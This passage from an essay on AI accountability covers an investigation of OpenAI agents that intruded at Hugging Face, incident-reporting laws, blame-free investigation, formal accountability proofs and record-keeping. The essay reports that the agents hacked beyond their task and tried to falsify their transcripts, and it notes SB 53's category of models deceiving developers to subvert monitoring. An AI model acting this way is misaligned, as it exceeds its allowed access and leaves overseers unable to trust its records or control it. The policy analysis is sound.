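OpenAI decided what the investigators could see and which dates they could cover. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had spread, or whether the company's planned remedies were adequate. Earlier misconduct during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems were also out of scope. The investigators could not run the research model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, or search the company's systems themselves.

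OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators state that, except where they say so, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. They acknowledge that fear of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

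On the LessWrong forum, a reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for these terms and called for the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash. Aviation investigations also keep some evidence confidential, but the comparison is fair on who decides, because in aviation a public authority sets the scope and controls the records.

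The voluntary arrangement still achieved a good deal. When the investigators complained that their first set of about 285 transcripts was too limited, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much larger one. The investigators published on 26 August, 44 days after the period they studied, whereas an air accident report often takes a year. Their account of the agents' conduct is probably reliable in outline, because it rests on messages and transcripts they could check against each other.

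It does not explain why the models behaved as they did or whether OpenAI took reasonable precautions. METR wants future investigations to cover such causes, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months.

METR also could not impose consequences, as a court can. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

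### Deadlines for reporting AI incidents

Three laws set time limits for telling a public authority about an AI incident.

| Law | Time limit | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
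| Article 73 of the EU AI Act | 15 days after the provider becomes aware, ten days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Main rules for high-risk systems postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |

The two American laws apply to developers of the most capable models, while Article 73 covers high-risk systems, whatever model they use. Article 73 will probably have little practical effect until the postponed rules apply. The New York figures come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

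The European time limits for reporting are maximums. Under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, a provider must report as soon as it has established a link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It can send an incomplete report first and add the rest later, so an unfinished engineering analysis doesn't justify a delay.

The time limits also start only when somebody notices the incident. The hospital group that took months to notice its late follow-ups could still meet a 15-day deadline, even if the logs for the first patients were already gone.

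#### Which incidents count

The definition of an incident may matter more than the number of days. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three kinds of critical safety incident under SB 53:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.

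The statute also counts it as an incident when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to produce such behaviour and demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk.

An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would not fall under the first three kinds of incident if it injured nobody and caused no catastrophe. It might fall under the last, because the agents tried to falsify their transcripts. OpenAI could argue that the agents did this during a test, but California could respond that the test was meant to measure hacking skill, not deception. They could also disagree about whether the behaviour had increased catastrophic risk.

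Article 73 likewise applies only when an incident has led to one of the listed harms. Rules in aviation and medicine also cover near misses. Investigators must examine serious incidents involving all but the smallest aircraft, even if everyone lands safely, and the FDA requires reports of malfunctions that could kill somebody if they happened again. Near misses are more common than disasters and can reveal the same weaknesses, so AI developers and regulators lose useful evidence if nobody has to report them.

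#### What happens to a report

In California, developers report to the Office of Emergency Services, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. The California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts these reports from the state's public records law and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties from companies that break the rules. The office or the attorney general may pass reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. Secrecy may encourage companies to be frank and keeps dangerous details from attackers, but outside researchers can't check the reports for patterns the way Babic and colleagues did with MAUDE.

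In Europe, the provider that reports an incident must also investigate it. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. This protects the evidence only until the provider sends its notice, after which it could install a new model. A stricter requirement would be: "Before changing the system, the provider shall store a copy of its full configuration and logs with a party that the provider does not control." An auditor could verify this by comparing the hashes and times.

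The authority has seven days from the provider's notice to take appropriate measures. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the purposes of reporting as early warning and clear accountability for providers. Early warning requires staff who can recognise a pattern across many reports, and accountability requires somebody with the expertise to challenge a provider that has investigated itself and found nothing wrong.

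### Whether blame-free investigation weakens accountability

Critics can object that an investigation without blame conflicts with accountability. Annex 13 forbids the investigating authority to publicly name the people involved, and it restricts the use of witness statements and cockpit voice recordings. A family that wants to know who ignored a warning may therefore not find out from the report. If accountability includes the possibility of consequences, as Bovens holds, such an investigation provides only part of it.

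In aviation, Annex 13 requires the safety investigation to be separate from any proceedings that apportion blame or liability, and suggests using different experts for each. Prosecutors, regulators and families can still bring cases. After the 737 MAX crashes, for example, American prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the FAA.

The separation exists because people who fear punishment may keep quiet. The engineer who kept quiet about the deleted invoices, for example, is more likely to tell someone who wants to prevent the next deletion than someone who may recommend dismissal. ICAO warns that witnesses may stop being open with investigators if authorities use protected records for other purposes. *Accident Investigators Are the Guardians of Public Safety* (*Air and Space Law*) links investigators' access to crucial evidence with their independence and their blame-free purpose.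 The argument is plausible and supported by long experience, but no randomized experiment has tested it.

The US Air Force uses the same approach. After a serious crash, a safety board can promise witnesses confidentiality, and the military uses the board's findings only to prevent accidents. A separate accident board then prepares a report for the public, the families and any legal proceedings.

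In practice the two sides can't be completely separate, because both need the wreckage and the recorders, and lawyers read the published report for clues. Witness statements are protected, but a designated authority can release them if it decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to this and future investigations. An engineer who talks to an investigator therefore can't know at the time whether the statement will stay protected.

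The reply succeeds if both proceedings exist and both can obtain the facts. For AI, the arrangement is incomplete because no public authority is required to find and publish the causes of the incident, although California's lawsuit may impose consequences on OpenAI. A company that expects to be sued also has good reason to refuse the next request for voluntary access to its records. A law could remove that choice by entitling an independent body to the records after a serious incident.

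Such a law would have to specify which records to protect. Interviews with engineers resemble witness statements, so the same case for keeping them out of court applies. An agent's log and configuration are closer to flight data, so a court should normally be able to obtain them, with trade secrets and personal data under seal. The agent's written reasoning is harder to classify because it can resemble a cockpit conversation, but the agent has no career or liberty to protect, so the usual reason for confidentiality doesn't apply.

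## Whether accountability itself can be verified

Even if a law entitled an independent body to the records, the body might never open them. A sceptic can use this point to argue that nobody can verify accountability before a system goes into use:

1. A check can establish that a system or organisation meets a requirement only if this depends on facts that someone can observe at the time of the check.
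2. Accountability consists in what a forum does after something goes wrong, when it questions the actor, judges the conduct and may impose consequences.
3. Nobody can observe those events before deployment, because they haven't happened yet.
4. So no check before deployment can establish that anyone is accountable for the system.

### Checking readiness in advance

The demand for observable facts, if applied strictly, would rule out most ordinary testing. The requirement that the stop command halt the agent within two seconds covers future uses of the command, and 200 timed trials are only evidence about how those will go. The sceptic can reply that a machine will probably behave the same way under the same conditions, while a regulator may change when its budget or director changes. That is a good reason to trust evidence about institutions less, but not to dismiss it.

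Emergency planners already check readiness for events that haven't happened. Makers of large airliners must show that everyone on a full aircraft can get out within 90 seconds with half the exits blocked. In 2006, 873 people left an Airbus A380 in 78 seconds. A real evacuation can take much longer. When a Japan Airlines jet caught fire in Tokyo in January 2024, all 379 people on board escaped, but it took them more than ten minutes.

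A company could rehearse an investigation in the same way. Suppose outsiders play the data protection authority and, without warning, ask about one wrong deletion that testers have planted in a copy of the customer database. They could check that:

- a manager with authority over rule 12, which lets the agent delete up to 20 rows without approval, appears within two working days;
- the company hands over the log, the configuration and the test reports within five;
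- the manager explains why the rule exists and answers follow-up questions;
- the panel can write a reasoned finding from what it received.

If the company passes ten such rehearsals, its failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent. Rehearsals also lack real stakes, so a manager who hands over a damaging test report in one might hide it if a large fine were possible. And the panel can't rehearse the real authority's decision to open a case.

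The premise about what accountability consists of is also too strong. In Bovens's definition the actor *may* face consequences, so the relation exists before any hearing, just as a borrower owes money before the lender asks for it. An auditor can read the law that lets the authority demand records and impose fines. But if the authority has had that power for 20 years and never used it, the law is weak evidence that anyone will be held to account.

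### Proving that a judge will find the culprit

Computer scientists define accountability more narrowly and can check for it before anyone uses the system. They apply this definition to security protocols, which are fixed rules for exchanging messages, for example in online voting. *Bridging Theory and Practice* (2026) includes accountability in a catalogue of properties that two automated proof tools can check, and notes that this usually requires a trusted judge.

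In *Accountability* (2010), Küsters, Truderung and Vogt proposed the first widely applicable definition of accountability. It uses a judge, a procedure that reads the evidence from a run of a protocol and returns a verdict. Roughly, a protocol is accountable if the judge never blames a party who followed the rules and, whenever a stated goal fails, blames at least one who broke them. The designers have to specify in advance who may be blamed for which failure, as *Programs as Actual Causes* (2015) points out. Küsters and colleagues applied the definition to protocols for contract signing, voting and auctions, found one of the protocols unusable in practice, and proposed a repair.

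Verdicts vary in precision. In *AUC*, Graf, Küsters and Rausch (2022) reserve the term "individual accountability" for verdicts in which every party named has misbehaved. A verdict that at least one of three parties misbehaved is weaker, but it can still be fair.

Suppose a company's agent gives a supplier's agent the number of a customer to delete, and both report the number to an auditor. The company reports 80471, and the supplier reports 80417.

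| What happened | Evidence without signatures | Extra evidence with signatures | Verdict with signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company sent 80417 but reported 80471. | Two different numbers | An instruction to delete 80417, signed by the company | The company is to blame. |
| The company sent 80471, and the supplier changed it. | Two different numbers | No signed instruction to delete 80417 | The supplier is to blame. |

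Without signatures, the auditor can tell only that either the company or the supplier misbehaved, not which one. The remedy is to require the company to sign each instruction, including a job number so that nobody can reuse an old instruction, and to forbid the supplier to act without a signature.

The example adapts the "Whodunit" puzzle from Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes's *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (2018). In the unsigned version, their proof software found counterexamples both to a rule that always blames the sender and to one that always blames the receiver. They then required the sender to sign and the receiver to forward the signature. The software took 112 seconds to prove that a judge can now correctly blame the sender for any mismatch.

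Such a proof covers every run the protocol model allows, including runs no tester would have thought of. It can also expose design mistakes. Künnemann and colleagues modelled a hospital system in which a doctor needs a supervisor's approval for certain unusual requests. Their first version contained two unintended flaws, one of which let a dishonest party reuse an approval for a different action. The software found both within five seconds.

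The sceptic's conclusion is therefore false if accountability means only that a judge can identify the culprit. But *Accountability in the Decentralised-Adversary Setting* (Künnemann, Garg and Backes, 2021) shows that even this narrower property is generally impossible to achieve in full if dishonest parties can communicate privately. For example, if B secretly tells A to attack and A does, the judge sees exactly what it would have seen if A had acted alone. The paper has the judge assume the simplest explanation, so the judge correctly blames A but misses B.

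According to *Dispute Resolution in Voting* (2020), a voting protocol can satisfy a definition of accountability like the one Küsters and colleagues proposed and still give no clear verdict when an honest voter complains that the authority recorded the wrong ballot.

### Who could have changed the outcome

*Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka and Pretschner, 2021) starts from causes instead of messages. It describes a system as variables and specifies how each depends on the others. An engineer chooses an event, lists the people and companies who might answer for it, and traces which of them can affect it. If the design doesn't fit the chosen definition of accountability, the engineer changes it.

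Their example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. In a simplified model, the car avoids the pedestrian if the software, the emergency brake or the safety driver changes its path. Uber had switched off the braking system supplied by Volvo, so the analysis excludes Volvo. In a design where the driver can take over, both Uber and the driver could have prevented the crash. In another design, the driver has no influence on the car, so changing the driver's action in the model doesn't prevent the crash, and only Uber can be accountable.

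Kacianka and Pretschner observe that a manufacturer may prefer to keep a driver in the loop because doing so makes the manufacturer's own accountability less clear. Their method could reveal this during design, before an accident puts a driver in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. But a model contains only the connections its author included, so leaving one out can clear someone who should be held accountable.

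The method also treats causal influence as necessary for accountability. This conflicts with Champagne and Tonkens's proposal that a commander could accept responsibility for a weapon without any other causal link to what it does. A commander with the power to refuse the weapon's use would meet this requirement, which is another reason to give the role that power.

### Justification and sanction

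In the two-party example, the auditor can establish that the company signed an instruction to delete customer 80417. A forum in Bovens's sense would also ask why the company signed it and whether the reason was good enough. The formal judge compares conduct with the protocol and doesn't assess whether the protocol was sensible. If the protocol allows the agents to destroy tax records and both agents follow it, the judge blames nobody. Künnemann, Garg and Backes also distinguish their notion from legal blame, which requires intent and foreseeability.

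Most of these definitions also leave out sanctions, but the one in *Towards a Formal Model of Accountability*, by Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Wright, includes punishment. Even so, proving that a protocol supports punishment doesn't prove that a court will impose it. Kacianka, Kelbert and Pretschner (2016) write in *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures* that legal proceedings "cannot be mechanized".

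The result of verification can depend entirely on how accountability is defined. Kacianka and Pretschner discuss a psychological definition, under which people are accountable if they expect that someone may evaluate their conduct. A company that kept no logs could satisfy this definition by bluffing, as long as its employees believed that auditors might check their work.

Before deployment, an auditor can verify that the records will identify whoever broke the rules, that somebody has a duty to answer, and that a forum has the power to act. The auditor can only predict whether the answer will be honest and whether the forum will use its power, so the sceptic is right about justification and sanction.

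### How record-keeping changes an organisation

Preparing for a forum mostly means keeping more records, which can change the work they describe. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, published in October 2025, study this effect. They build on Philip Agre's idea of "capture", the reorganisation of work so that computers can track it. Agre divided the process into five phases, which might look like this in a company that starts to record code reviews:

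1. Analysis: the company divides reviewing into units, such as opening a change, commenting and approving.
2. Articulation: it defines how the units fit together, for example that a reviewer must open a change before approving it.
3. Imposition: managers require everyone to review code in this way.
4. Instrumentation: software records each step, and reviewers start to work with the record in mind.
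5. Elaboration: managers and auditors analyse the records and adjust the system.

A reviewer who used to discuss problems at a colleague's desk may now type a short comment instead, because the conversation would leave no record.

Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems.

| Respondents' answers | Share |
|---|---|
| Their organisation automatically records information about its system. | 87% |
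| It uses records to monitor or improve staff performance. | 47% |
| It keeps records to comply with laws or regulations. | 31% |
| Record-keeping has changed the organisation. | 58% |
| Employees have tried to resist or evade it. | 23% |
| Outsiders have queried or challenged the records. | 11% |

Of the 58 people who reported changes in their organisation, 50 considered them positive. Some said colleagues had become more careful, but one described people who altered many records to meet their performance targets and changed them back after the audit. An auditor could detect this by comparing the records with copies from a month before and a month after the audit.

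The survey shows that evasion is common enough to plan for, but not that a quarter of organisations falsify records. Respondents came from an online panel, and most had no more than five years' experience. They reported impressions, not before-and-after measurements. Some of what the survey counted as evasion involved employees who struggled with the software.

A wider worry is that firms will put their effort into documents instead of the systems those documents describe. Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often check an organisation's control systems instead of the work itself, and that organisations adapt to make themselves auditable. An AI company could likewise assign more staff to writing risk assessments than to testing for the risks.

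But missing documents can be worse. Chappidi and colleagues mention a British police force that deleted the images of people its face recognition system had not matched. The deletion was meant to protect privacy, but it made it harder to assess whether the system was fair. Published records have also let outsiders find faults that companies had not announced. Bekavac and Mayer could identify 13 gaps in X's account of its recommendation system only because X had released the code.

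Both effects are real, and which one dominates probably depends on whether outsiders can check the firm's documents against independent evidence. Embellishing a risk assessment is much riskier for a firm when a researcher can run the same tests and publish the results than when nobody else can test the system.

### Four kinds of claim that resist verification

The parts of the principles that remain after all this testing resist verification for different reasons.

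| Kind | Example | Best available substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluative terms | Maintenance officers have an "appropriate" understanding of the helicopter model. | An assurance case that an independent reviewer has the power to reject |
| Future conduct of institutions | The regulator will investigate a serious failure. | Legal powers, a sufficient budget, rehearsals and the regulator's record in past cases |
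| States of mind | The approver reached an independent judgment. | Planted errors, and trials in which two groups see opposite recommendations |
| Relations between organisations | A supplier will hand over its logs after an incident. | A contract with a deadline, copies of the logs held by a third party, and joint rehearsals |

People can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether an evaluative term applies. Two reviewers may both know that an officer scored 16 out of 20 and overruled nine wrong clearances out of ten, yet differ over whether that is appropriate. More evidence won't settle this disagreement, but someone with authority can decide and give reasons that others can challenge.

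People may agree on what a proper investigation by a regulator would look like and still be unable to know whether one will happen. The regulator's past conduct is the best guide, but policy can change quickly. The Defense Department's memorandum of January 2026 set up a board that can waive many existing requirements, so a check of officials' conduct from the previous year may no longer describe how they behave.

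Nobody can directly observe an approver's current state of mind. As with the officers in the drone defence, trials measure groups, so they can't show what one person was thinking. In what Romanchuk and Bondar call a responsibility vacuum, the approver may also have had too little time to think.

Accountability between organisations is hard to verify because each holds only part of the evidence. The company can show that it sent an instruction, and the supplier can show that it keeps logs, but this doesn't show that the two sets of records fit together. A joint rehearsal tests whether they do. It won't reveal a private agreement between the two firms to lose the logs, which resembles B's secret message to A.

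One sentence can contain all four kinds of claim. For example, "A commander remains accountable for the appropriate use of the contractor's system" requires a judgment about what is appropriate, attention from the commander, cooperation from the contractor, and a forum willing to hold the commander to account. An engineer who separates these claims can at least choose a suitable substitute for each.

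### Better specifications or duties on people

One view is that these claims are hard to verify because nobody has specified the principles well enough. Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022) argue in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* that abstract principles need to become concrete and enforceable. They would ask who is accountable, to whom, for what, by which standards, for what purpose and by what mechanism. "Humans remain accountable" answers only the first question, and vaguely. A better version might begin: "The operations manager shall answer to the data protection authority for every deletion under rule 12."

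Cryptography gives some support to defining accountability precisely. Küsters and colleagues found weaknesses in existing protocols once they had a precise definition to test them against. "Appropriate" may likewise stand for a list that nobody has written down. Vagueness also favours companies with good lawyers, who can defend almost any conduct as appropriate. It can be unfair to the people held accountable, too, because a manager could face punishment under a rule that nobody had stated beforehand. Kacianka and Pretschner cite the political scientist Staffan Lindberg, who holds that accountability requires a standard or measurable expectations.

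On the rival view, the principles are duties on people rather than properties of systems, so it is a mistake to look for accountability in the software. *Accountability in Computer Systems* (Kroll, 2020) accepts that values such as fairness are abstract and contested, and places accountability on those who create, operate and control the systems. Similarly, a doctor has a duty of care even if a hospital can't verify in advance that the doctor will honour it, and even if the doctor later breaks it.

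A duty to answer also covers failures that nobody foresaw, which a list of requirements cannot do. As with the helicopter exam, a manager who met every requirement might claim to have nothing left to explain. Duties still affect engineering. Hulstijn argues in *Computational Accountability* that because a person or company remains responsible for an automated decision, designers have to build the system so that it can supply evidence.

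The case for better specification is strongest for relations between organisations, where "The supplier shall deliver its logs within 24 hours" is better than "Suppliers shall cooperate". The case is weakest for states of mind and the future conduct of institutions, because no wording can make these observable before deployment. The second view fits these better, since people can have a duty to be attentive or to investigate honestly even if nobody can prove in advance that they will.

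That leaves the objection about fairness. Courts have long judged people by whether they took "reasonable care", a standard as vague as "appropriate", but past cases give people some idea of what to expect. Managers of AI agents have few past cases to go by. Until there are more, written requirements are the clearest warning they can get. Meeting those requirements should count in a manager's favour, but it can't be a complete defence if the system fails in a way that the requirements didn't mention but the manager should have noticed.
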